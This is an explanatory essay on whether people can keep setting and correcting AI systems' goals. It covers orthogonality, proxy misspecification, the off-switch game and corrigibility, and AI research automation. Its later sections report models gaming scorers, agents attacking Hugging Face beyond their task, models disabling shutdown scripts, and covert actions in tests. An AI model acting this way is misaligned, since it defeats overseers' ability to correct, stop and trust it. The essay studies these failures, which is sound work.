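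But the colleague's judgements are useful in a way that her score doesn't show. Suppose a software update makes the machine worse, so that it is right on 80 per cent of scans instead of 95. If both doctors kept approving every answer, they would notice nothing unusual. But if the colleague writes down her own answer before she sees the machine's, she will disagree with it on about 380 scans in every 1,000 instead of 320, a change too large to be likely by chance. She can then ask for an investigation, even if she can't tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. A person can therefore help to detect that a machine has gone wrong without being good enough to improve its ordinary answers. This kind of check is expensive, because someone has to keep doing work that usually makes no difference to the result.

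Judging teams by accuracy also assumes that people agree on what counts as a right answer. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that it can make sense to keep a person involved when an AI system does not share human values, even if the team scores worse than the machine alone. For example, a patient may refuse the treatment that would give her the longest life because it could leave her too ill to do the things she wants to live for. A test that counts only years of life would record her choice as an error.

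In a Washington Post interview that Friedel excerpts, Kasparov called the machine an amplifier, which can increase both the good and the harm that people do. This is plausible if people choose what to amplify, but his experiments with chess teams could not test whether they would, because the rules of chess had already set both partners' goal. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues collected could not test this either, since researchers chose the tasks and how to score them. A doctor could raise her team's accuracy to 98.5 per cent while an AI system decided which patients she saw and which diseases were worth looking for, and a doctor who left every scan to the machine could still decide the hospital's goals.

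## Stating a goal and keeping the power to change it

The doctor who leaves every scan to a machine can stay in charge of the hospital's goals only if the machine pursues the goals she chose and lets her change them when she realizes she chose badly.

### The case for goal-setting

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that this can work. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, which he adapted from a 2018 book, he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal and says that the goals themselves are "extraneous to the intelligence". People associate cleverness with ambition because natural selection, a competitive process, gave humans both, but engineers can design a machine without the ambition. Pinker's example is the shmoo, a comic-strip creature that uses considerable ingenuity to barbecue itself for people to eat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*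 similarly argues that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that makes animals want to dominate others.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has proposed a design that would put the goals in people's hands. As LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, describes it, the machine would work in four steps:

1. It estimates the current state of the world.
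2. It predicts what would follow from various sequences of actions.
3. It gives each sequence a cost.
4. It carries out the sequence with the lowest cost.

People would control the third step, because they would decide what counts as a cost:

cost of a plan = distance from the goal at the end + guardrail penalties along the way

LeCun's example is a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The machine first makes a high-level plan, which includes getting to the airport. That step becomes a subgoal with its own more detailed plan, which includes going down to the street and finding a taxi. Guardrails apply at every level, so the machine could not save time by driving through a crowd. According to Crest Africa, LeCun said in 2025 that he would hardwire AI systems to pursue only the objectives people gave them, subject to rules such as not running people over. Digital Watch's *Steering the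 future of AI* reports that he compares the risk from such systems to the risk of flying.

An attraction of this design is that engineers would know where to find the machine's goal. Nobody writes a goal into today's language models this way. Developers train them instead, as LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss in *Learning Abstractions*. The model produces many answers, people rate them, and training adjusts the model to give higher scores to the answers people liked.

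### The same premise with a bad goal

Nick Bostrom shares Pinker's premise but reaches a much less comfortable conclusion. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he calls this premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. Pinker concludes that a clever machine need not want to rule people. The thesis also implies that such a machine might not care about people, and that making it cleverer would not change this. Bostrom adds that a machine with a simple goal such as counting sand would be easier to build than one with human values.

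Kant's view that a fully rational being would be moral does not refute the thesis, because by intelligence Bostrom means only skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain that will come on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, a machine could fail to grasp moral truths that a fully rational being would see, and still be very good at achieving its goals. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't have complicated goals, and a system whose goal was to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Like Hume's view, the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a machine a goal of one's choosing, as Bostrom warns in a footnote.

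A machine may also have a reason to survive even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which it can't do if it is switched off. Bostrom extends this to most goals that reach some way into the future. A machine is more likely to achieve such a goal if it continues to exist and nobody changes the goal. For software, he thinks keeping the goal is more basic than survival, because a program can copy itself. This reasoning is weaker for short tasks. A robot whose goal covered only the next ten seconds would gain little by resisting its owner. But people want AI systems to do long tasks, and they want to be able to change their minds halfway through.

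People might try to avoid the problem by building only AI tools that suggest plans and leave humans to carry them out. AISafety.info points out that someone could easily turn a good planning tool into an agent by telling it to keep thinking of actions that make a goal more likely and to execute them.

### From a wish to what the machine learns

Suppose a head teacher wants an AI tutor to help her pupils understand mathematics. She has to put this goal into words, engineers have to turn the words into a training signal, and the tutor has to learn the intended goal from the signal. The goal can change at each step.

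She might write "improve the pupils' mathematics". She doesn't mention sleep, friendships or other subjects, because no human tutor would need to be told. She may also want things she hasn't thought of. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares incomplete goals like this to contracts. Economists have long known that contracts leave things out, because people make mistakes, cannot enforce some terms, or find that thinking of everything takes too much effort.

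Pinker believes that a clever machine would fill in what the head teacher left out, since interpreting a speaker's intentions is part of intelligence. He finds it absurd that a machine could be brilliant enough to rewire brains and yet make elementary blunders about what people mean. Language models have largely proved him right. A chatbot asked to "kill the light" will understand that the speaker wants it switched off. But Pinker also insists that thinking is different from wanting, and this counts against his own reassurance. The tutor could understand that the head teacher cares about her pupils' sleep and still not aim to protect it.

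To train the tutor, engineers need a number that goes up when the tutor does well, and they might use exam marks. The marks are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for understanding. People tend to choose proxies that are easy to measure. For a video site, for example, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider advertising revenue easy to measure, the quality of people's engagement costly to measure, and the well-being of the community extremely difficult to measure. The ratings that developers use to train language models are also a proxy, because they record how good an answer looked to the person rating it.

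A training signal can fail even if it gives by far the largest reward for the right thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a system that gets a very large reward for reaching its final goal and, by mistake, a much smaller one for being at a subgoal on the way. Suppose the tutor earns 1,000 points when a pupil masters the course, and 50 points for every lesson a pupil spends revising for the final exam. A pupil who masters the course leaves, and the next one will not be ready to revise for about 1,000 lessons. A tutor that helps its pupils finish therefore averages about 1 point per lesson, while one that keeps a single pupil revising for ever earns 50. A small bonus for a subgoal can thus do similar damage to replacing the final goal with a subgoal, as Wiener's factory owner did.

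Finally, the tutor learns whatever raised the number in training, and several different aims might have raised it equally well. A tutor that aims at understanding and one that aims at high marks will behave the same way as long as teaching is the only way to raise marks. They will behave differently once the second tutor can get the exam paper.

LeCun's design would close part of this gap, since engineers would put the objectives in directly, but they would still have to write them. The design includes a hard-wired module that measures the machine's "discomfort", which LeCun suggests might respond to hunger, pain, curiosity and the joy of people nearby. Byrnes argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to put in the module to get a system that is both very capable and controllable. For instance, a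 machine that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure that people can't stop it from recharging.

Joy is even harder to specify because nobody can write a formula for it. Byrnes instead imagines people scoring video clips from 1 to 10 and a neural network learning to predict their scores. A machine that tried to maximise the network's output might strap people to beds and keep them on heroin, so delirious that they thanked it repeatedly. It might also make strange films that the network mistakenly gives top marks. Byrnes thinks some failure of this kind is likely, though he does not predict these exact outcomes.

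LeCun wants the module to be unchangeable so that the machine cannot drift into bad behaviour. But if the engineers made a mistake in it, no one could fix it without rebuilding the machine. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* notes that people could change the machine's motives only through another component, which adjusts how much each built-in drive counts, and that LeCun does not specify the guardrails. LeCun's paper was an early sketch, so he may still specify them. Simple guardrails would probably prevent some simple harms, since a car can brake for pedestrians without a theory of human welfare. It is much less clear what guardrail would stop an AI tutor from neglecting everything except marks.

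### A goal that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked out when an incomplete goal does harm. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each. They can give the machine a goal that includes only some of these features. Resources are limited, so the machine can eventually increase one feature only by reducing another.

For example, suppose each pupil has 100 units of time and effort. She spends *a* on mathematics and *b* on everything else, and what she gets out of life is:

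true value = √a + √b, where a + b ≤ 100

The square roots mean that each extra unit of anything helps less than the one before. At the start she spends 40 units on each and leaves 20 unused. The tutor's goal mentions only mathematics, so it tries to make √a as large as possible. Suppose it uses up the spare units first:

| Mathematics (a) | Everything else (b) | Tutor's score (√a) | True value (√a + √b) |
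|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 6.32 | 12.65 |
| 60 | 40 | 7.75 | 14.07 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.94 | 13.42 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.49 | 12.65 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

The tutor's score rises throughout. The true value rises while there are spare units to use, then falls as the tutor takes time from everything else. At 90 and 10 the pupil is exactly as well off as when she started, and by the end she has lost about a fifth of the value she started with. The harm comes late. The first ten units the tutor takes from *b* reduce the true value by only 0.23, while the last ten reduce it by 2.65.

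Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under very general conditions, every feature the goal leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level if the machine's work settles into a final state. If an omitted feature were above that level, the machine could still reduce it a little to get a better score.

They also prove when this must be very bad for people. In the example, the damage is limited because *b* cannot fall below zero. But the true value will eventually fall below any given level if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad for people, which is often the case when each feature matters less the more of it there is. Second, some omitted feature must be able to get bad enough. The result then holds however the machine searches for its solution and whichever features the goal includes, as long as it omits at least one.

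One example is a video site whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The site starts with a random or chronological ranking, so diversity and well-being are high. If the designers tell the machine to maximise revenue and engagement quality, things get better for a while, level off and then get much worse. The designers would end up worse off than when they started whichever two features they chose.

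The result assumes that the machine pursues its goal as far as it can, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists it among several works that discuss limiting a system's power to optimise. A weaker tutor that stopped at 60 and 40 would have done only good, so a good record with a weak machine is poor evidence about a stronger one with the same goal. Pinker trusts engineers to test a machine before they give it control, but engineers who ended their test at 60 and 40 would have judged the tutor a success.

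One remedy is to stop the machine from affecting anything not included in its goal. If *b* has to stay at 40, the tutor can only use the spare units, and every gain in its score is a real gain for the pupil. But the machine would have to leave alone many things that nobody has listed.

People could also keep changing the goal. At 60 and 40, another unit of *b* is worth more to the pupil than another unit of *a*, so the head teacher could tell the tutor to increase *b* instead. Once the tutor has moved ten units from *a* to *b*, the pupil has 50 of each and a true value of 14.14, the highest possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that each change like this improves matters if the new goal names the features that matter most at that moment, the machine wastes nothing, and it does not change the world faster than people can react. If the head teacher did not check until the tutor had moved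 forty units, she would find 20 and 80, which is worth 13.42, less than before she intervened.

If the machine might waste resources without limit, there is no such guarantee in the model, and the safest policy is to switch the machine off at once. All of this also depends on the machine letting people change its goal, and Bostrom's argument suggests it would have a reason not to let them.

### When a machine has a reason to ask

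In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) tried to design a machine with an incentive to preserve people's ability to switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for a particular person, but it is uncertain what that is. It is considering an action whose value to her, *U*, could be positive or negative. If the machine is off, the value is 0.

The machine can act immediately, bypassing the human, or switch itself off. It can also tell her what it plans to do and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game in which chance picks *U*, the value of the planned action to the human, and only she sees the result.

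If the machine acts without asking, the expected value is E[*U*], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If it asks a human who never makes mistakes, the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)], because she will let it go ahead when *U* is positive and switch it off when *U* is negative. This is never less than E[*U*], so asking never lowers the expected value, and it raises it whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

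Suppose the machine thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that *U* is +10 and a 10 per cent chance that it is −20:

acting: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

asking a faultless human: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

So it asks. But now suppose that the human makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time. She will stop some good actions and allow some bad ones:

asking a human who errs: 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8

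This is less than 7, so the machine stops asking and acts on its own. It would tolerate an error rate of up to about 18 per cent.

The kind of mistake she makes also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. If she still stopped 20 per cent of the good actions but allowed only 6 per cent of the disastrous ones, asking would be worth about 7.1, so the machine would ask after all.

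They give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler a big red off switch. When the machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, they show that:

gain from asking = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here μ is the machine's best estimate of *U*, and σ² is the variance of its beliefs, which measures how unsure it is. *r* measures how strongly the human's permission depends on the true value of the action, and *c* is the chance that she overrules what the machine would have done. The machine therefore has more reason to ask when it is unsure and she judges well, and less when it is confident and she often overrules it.

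This is a problem for people who direct a machine more capable than themselves, because the machine will usually be confident and they will often be wrong. The doctor was right in only 7 of her 304 disagreements with a machine, so it would treat her much as the car treats the toddler.

Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. A machine with no idea what people want would have no basis for choosing which action to propose, so it would be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that extra uncertainty reduces the machine's usefulness more when it has more options to choose from.

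### A machine that has learned all it can

Even a machine that starts out unsure will become more confident as it learns. If the machine in the example became 99 per cent sure that its action was good, the figures would change as follows:

| Machine's confidence | Acting | Asking a faultless human | Asking a human who errs 20% of the time | Highest error rate it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 6.8 | 18% |
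| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the machine can learn about *U* only from whether the human presses the switch. They also concede that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know and then decide for itself. A machine that had studied people for years might be able to predict what the human would say, and it would then learn nothing by asking. It might still have doubts about what was good for her, but she could not settle them.

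If a machine learned what a person wanted by watching her behaviour, its growing confidence would be harmless as long as it had learned correctly. But if it misunderstood how people's behaviour reveals what they want, more evidence might only make it more confident in the wrong answer, and when she tried to stop it, it would conclude that she was making a mistake.

An alternative is to make accepting correction part of the machine's aim, so that it no longer depends on the machine being uncertain. A machine is corrigible if it is disposed to let its operators correct it, change its goals or switch it off. In the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and three colleagues tried to achieve this by adjusting the machine's scoring so that it would expect the same score whether or not people switched it off. In the example, the machine expects 7 points from acting, so it would also get 7 points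 for being off. It would then have no reason to resist the off switch, but no reason to keep the switch working either. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this approach can at best make the machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

A more direct approach is to make following instructions the machine's goal. If the operator tells it to stop, stopping becomes its goal, so it stops even if it is 99 per cent sure that the operator is wrong. It does not weigh the instruction against other evidence.

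By the machine's own estimate, obeying an operator who errs 20 per cent of the time has a cost. It is 0.2 points when the machine is 90 per cent confident and 1.8 points when it is 99 per cent confident. However, the machine's estimate may be wrong. If it is 99 per cent confident but its actions are really good only half the time, the true figures are:

acting: 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5

asking: 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.2 × 20 = 2

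Her judgement is now worth 7 points, although she is as fallible as before. Corrigibility therefore protects people against a machine that is confidently mistaken, but it requires a larger sacrifice as the machine becomes more confident, and people can't easily tell whether that confidence is justified.

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) considers it naive to want a machine that follows orders precisely, because orders can be ambiguous, contradictory or malicious. He says researchers favour something closer to an ideal adviser. Some of his concerns can be answered, since a machine could ask when an order is unclear, and designers could limit who may give it orders. Malicious orders are harder to deal with, because the more a machine decides which orders to carry out, the less control its operators have over it.

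Yampolskiy also argues that nobody can fully control a superintelligent machine. He is considering the hardest case, a machine that keeps improving itself. He accepts that safer AI is achievable, but he does not count partial safety as success. People may still be able to control weaker machines well enough to benefit from them.

Developers would have to instil corrigibility through the same imperfect steps as any other goal, and a machine could learn to obey only when someone is watching. Corrigibility would also go against the tendency Bostrom describes for a machine to protect its goals from change. But he lists exceptions, including a machine with a final goal about its own goals, and corrigibility would be a goal of that kind. A small error in corrigibility, unlike one in other goals, need not be permanent, because people can correct it later if the machine is corrigible enough to let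 them.

### What current systems do

AI systems now do enough on their own to provide some evidence. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes got high scores on programming tasks by exploiting the scoring method. When METR asked the model whether the user had wanted this, it said no. The model had understood the request, as Pinker would expect, and pursued the score anyway. In June 2026 METR reported that a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had also gamed tests, and said that its estimates of the length of tasks the model could complete were not robust.

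A much more serious case followed a month later, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents that it believed to be isolated. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. If so, pursuing the proxy led them to attack a real company, which nobody had asked them to do.

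People could still stop these agents, but they were slow to learn that they should. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Wiener warned that operators might not learn in time that they should press the switch, which describes this case fairly well.

There is also some evidence of machines resisting shutdown. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that o3 and some other models sometimes disabled a script that would have shut them down before they had finished their tasks. A few did so even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. This does not show that they wanted to survive, because developers train models to finish tasks, and a model that has learned to remove obstacles may treat a shutdown as one, like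 Russell's robot with the coffee.

Still, models follow instructions most of the time. Companies rely on them every day for programming and research, which would be impossible if models routinely ignored requests. Several other models that Palisade tested let themselves be shut down when told to. Researchers design many of these tests to tempt a model into misbehaving, so the failure rates are probably higher than in ordinary use.

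Training can also reduce such failures. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models to consider written rules against covert actions before acting. In tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. However, the trained models were also more likely to notice that they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement. Even a low rate can mean many failures when one person directs many agents. If 0.4 per cent of 30,000 agents acted covertly, that would be 120 agents, and their director would have to spot them from about one line of text a day from each agent.

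In September 2026 Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. People had the upper hand in this case because the model misbehaved during the tests and not only after its release, so OpenAI noticed the problem and could hold the model back.

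## Whether people stay better at choosing goals

Even a machine that accepted every correction would need someone to tell it what to aim at. People who expect this job to stay human often say that people will always set the goals, which can mean any of three things:

- *Authority.* People have the right to set the goals.
- *Self-knowledge.* People are the best source of information about what they want.
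- *Skill.* People are better than machines at turning what they want into good goals.

A couple who hire an architect to design their house have the final say, because they own the land and are paying. They also know best that they like to eat breakfast in the sun and that noise keeps them awake. But the architect is probably better at working out what the house should be like, though nobody thinks this entitles her to choose it for them. She asks whether an elderly parent might move in one day, and she knows that the wall of glass they want would make the bedroom unbearable in July.

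In the same way, machines could become better than people at choosing goals without gaining any right to choose them. But the couple can use their authority well only if they can tell from the architect's drawings whether they would hate living in the house. They don't need to be as good as the architect, since it is usually easier to recognise a bad plan than to draw a good one. To keep the upper hand, people therefore need some skill at judging goals, though not necessarily more than the machines have.

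### Prediction and judgement

*Prediction Machines* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, gives a reason to expect human judgement to become more valuable as AI improves. They say AI makes prediction cheaper, where prediction means using the information one has to fill in information one lacks. A decision also needs judgement, by which they mean knowing how good or bad each result would be for the person deciding. Just as people buy more ink when printers become cheaper, they have more use for judgement when prediction does.

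For example, suppose a drug gives every patient exactly one of four equally likely side effects: nausea, drowsiness, trembling hands or loss of taste. One patient could tolerate three of them, but the fourth would spoil her life. The drug is worth +4 to her if she gets one of the tolerable three and −8 if she gets the fourth, while refusing it is worth 0. To work out which side effect she couldn't live with, she would have to think hard about what matters to her.

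| | She hasn't worked out which side effect she couldn't bear | She has |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast of her side effect | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect forecast | 1 | 3 |

If she takes the drug without a forecast, it is worth 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1 on average. Thinking about the side effects doesn't help her, because she can't tell which one she will get. A forecast alone doesn't help either, because she doesn't know which side effect to avoid. With both, she refuses the drug only when she would get the side effect she couldn't bear, and the average rises to 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. The forecast therefore raises the value of her judgement from 0 to 2 points.

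This argument may not protect the human role for good, because people's choices leave records. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb accept that a machine that has seen enough of those choices may learn to predict people's judgement too. If thousands of patients have already faced this decision, a machine might notice that violinists refuse the drug when it would make their hands tremble and that cooks refuse it when it would take away their sense of taste.

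Suppose someone names the side effect that the patient couldn't bear, and is right with probability *q*. She takes the drug in the three cases out of four where the forecast is a different side effect. If the named one was right, she gains 4 each time. If it was wrong, two of the three side effects she accepts are bearable and one is not, which averages out at zero. So:

value of the decision = 0.75 × 4 × *q* = 3*q*

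If her own reflection is right 80 per cent of the time, she gets 2.4. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time gets her 2.7, so she would do better to let it judge for her.

The patient remains the authority on what she wants in one respect. The machine's makers can know that it is right 90 per cent of the time only because patients later told them how they had fared. A machine can therefore forecast what she will want better than she can, but whether the forecast was right still depends on what she finds bearable.

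Past choices are also a flawed guide. Some patients chose badly, and some decisions have no precedent. The record becomes less useful once patients start taking the machine's advice. If every violinist follows its advice to refuse the drug, nobody will find out which of them would have been glad to take it, and the next machine will learn that violinists always refuse. Human judgement is therefore hardest to replace where people have faced few similar decisions, as with many of the largest decisions about what AI is for.

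### From "cure this disease" to a list of staff

Most of the important choices come after someone has set the final goal. Suppose a health minister tells an AI system to cure a disease that kills 10,000 people a year. Almost nobody would object to that goal, but it leaves a great deal open:

| Subgoal to settle | Two possible answers | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a cure | Removing the disease, or making it harmless with a daily pill | Whether patients need treatment for life |
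| Whom to help first | The sickest patients, or the largest group | Who dies while waiting |
| Method | Gene therapy, or a vaccine | Whether the cure helps people who are already ill |
| Budget | New money, or money from cancer care | Whether other patients lose treatment |
| Hires | Geneticists, or vaccine researchers | What the ministry can do in five years |
| Acceptable risk | A slow trial, or a fast one | How many volunteers die |

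Every combination of answers is a way of obeying the minister. Even the rows that look technical contain questions of value. Suppose a slow trial would take three years, with one expected death among the volunteers, while a fast one would take a year and have 20. If the cure works, the fast trial saves two years of deaths, or 20,000 people, at the cost of 19 more volunteers. A system that simply counted expected deaths would choose the fast trial whenever the cure had more than about one chance in a thousand of working:

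19 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 0.001

Many people would think it wrong to run such a dangerous trial on such a slim chance, even with willing volunteers. The minister may agree, but she didn't say so in her instruction, and all she would see of the trial is a line in a plan stating its length.

Subgoals also affect which final goals are possible later. After five years of work on gene therapy, the ministry might employ 400 geneticists and nobody who knows how to make a vaccine. Whoever chose the staff would have narrowed the minister's options without contradicting her, since she could still order a vaccine but would have to wait years for it.

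She could reserve some subgoals for herself, such as any that put volunteers at risk or take money from other patients. This seems sensible and would take little of her time. But she would have to foresee which rows of the table matter, and people have little practice at spelling out their goals. *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026) argues that human effort is shifting towards planning and evaluation as AI does more of the production. Yet it finds that people at work often leave their goals unexpressed or confuse them with outputs. For example, the minister's staff might write "a 200-page plan by March" when they meant "fewer deaths".

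### Who chooses the research at AI companies

AI companies are a good place to test the claim about skill, because they delegate a lot of research to their own systems and have begun to publish figures about it. OpenAI sorts this work using a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. Epoch AI wrote its own list because the standard American database of occupations is too vague. For example, the database says computer scientists analyse problems to develop solutions, which could mean choosing a research programme or fixing a bug. Epoch AI's list has six phases, and the first is deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.

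In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day of human work. However, the company wrote that "people still set our research priorities" and that its staff also choose which findings to follow up and when to release a system.

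That statement is about authority, and it would still be true if OpenAI's staff approved everything their agents proposed. Two other figures are more relevant to skill. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows that the agents needed people, but not whether people corrected a technical mistake or changed the aim. OpenAI also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because decisions are short. "Drop the vaccine and work on gene therapy" is eight words, but could take a hundred thousand lines of code to carry out.

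Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude, its own AI system, carries out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which also comes from Epoch AI:

| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| AL0 | AI is not involved |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
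| AL5 | AI finds the problem, works out what to do, tests a solution and deploys it with no person involved |

In August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting point as 1 per cent in March. None of the work was at AL5.

"Leads" is a misleading word for AL4, because a person still writes the prompt that sets the task. Anthropic could reach 100 per cent at this level even if people chose every project. The index mainly measures how many subgoals people have handed over, and they handed over many in six months.

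The figure is also uncertain because Anthropic calculated it itself from internal records such as Slack messages, which may omit decisions people made in conversation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of model use in one of the company's risk reports and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Outside evaluators may soon be able to check such claims, since Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give them access comparable to that of its own employees.

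### Good engineers with poor judgement

Anthropic compares Claude's progress to a career. A new employee carries out a task someone else has specified, a more experienced one receives a goal and chooses the method, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reported that Claude could match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but was still much worse at choosing goals.

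One of its experiments shows how well agents can do when people have already chosen the goal. People chose the problem, which was whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and wrote the scoring rule. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's full ability. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. Claude-powered agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, though their result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

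Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without a scoring rule. They gave it the central question of each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent could not look up the answers. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper had spent months on the same question, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

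The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents proposed research directions very similar to the authors' own, so generating ideas was not the main difficulty. But they dismissed these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts dozens of times, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats rather than rethinking the research. They also finished hours early, with more than half of the money for the model unspent. A person with that much time and money left, and a paper they knew was inadequate, would probably have started again.

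These are failures at choosing subgoals: when to abandon an approach, how much evidence is enough, and what to do with spare time. People chose the main question, so the study doesn't test whether agents could find one worth asking.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are also a very small sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result probably doesn't depend on one company's model. Both companies have since released stronger models, so the study shows where judgement was lacking in mid-2026 but not how long that will last.

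Anthropic has some evidence that AI judgement is improving. Its researchers collected 129 moments when a person working with Claude had taken a detour. They showed various models the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then decided whether the model or the person had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

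The researchers had deliberately picked moments when people chose poorly. On another 127 moments when the person's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If a share *s* of a researcher's decisions are like the detours and the rest are like the strong moves, the model wins overall when:

0.64*s* + 0.20(1 − *s*) > 0.5, or *s* > 0.68

So the April model would be the better guide only for someone who chose poorly in more than two-thirds of cases. This is a rough estimate, because both sets are extreme and a Claude model did the judging. But it suggests that even after the rise from 51 to 64 per cent, models are still far from outperforming good researchers.

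### How to tell whether research taste is being automated

Researchers use the word "taste" for the ability to choose problems that matter, know which results to trust and recognise a dead end. The amount of code that agents write is poor evidence of their taste. A drop in how often people step in is also ambiguous, because the agents may be choosing better or people may have stopped checking.

A laboratory could test directly whether its researchers choose projects better than its AI agents do. It could ask each group to propose fifty projects, give every project the same computing power, and have judges rate the results a year later without knowing who proposed what. If the agents' projects were consistently better, people would have lost their advantage in choosing what to work on.

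A cheaper test would be for the laboratory to carry out a few randomly chosen proposals that its researchers had rejected. If these did as well as the projects the researchers had selected, the researchers' choices would no longer be improving the results, and they would be like the doctor who overrules a better machine. They might still have good reasons to choose, for instance because a project that succeeds could be dangerous.

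Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research enormously even if it never acquires taste. Most progress comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude already does well. People would then spend their time setting directions for far more work than before. The company already has many more ideas than it can pursue, and its staff struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would expect roughly this, since choosing what to do becomes more valuable when the work itself is easier to do. But having more work to direct also leaves people less time for each choice, and may push them to let AI make some of the choices too.

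### Goals that a machine writes for a person

People may have a much safer lead in choosing goals for their own lives, which nobody else knows as much about. An early attempt to help them choose went badly. Lieder, Chen and colleagues (*A Cautionary Tale About AI-Generated Goal Suggestions*, 2022) built a program that asked people to list their goals, the steps towards them, how much each goal was worth and how long it would take. It then recommended the goal whose next steps offered the most value per hour.

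In an experiment with 259 participants, people rated the program's suggestions as less useful than goals they chose unaided, and even less useful than suggestions picked at random from their own lists. They planned to spend a median of 2 hours on the suggested goal in the next week, compared with 8 hours on one they had chosen themselves. Lieder and colleagues think the program steered people away from what mattered most because its measure, value per hour, mostly favoured whatever they could finish quickly. The program was not a language model, and it failed because its measure of value was badly chosen.

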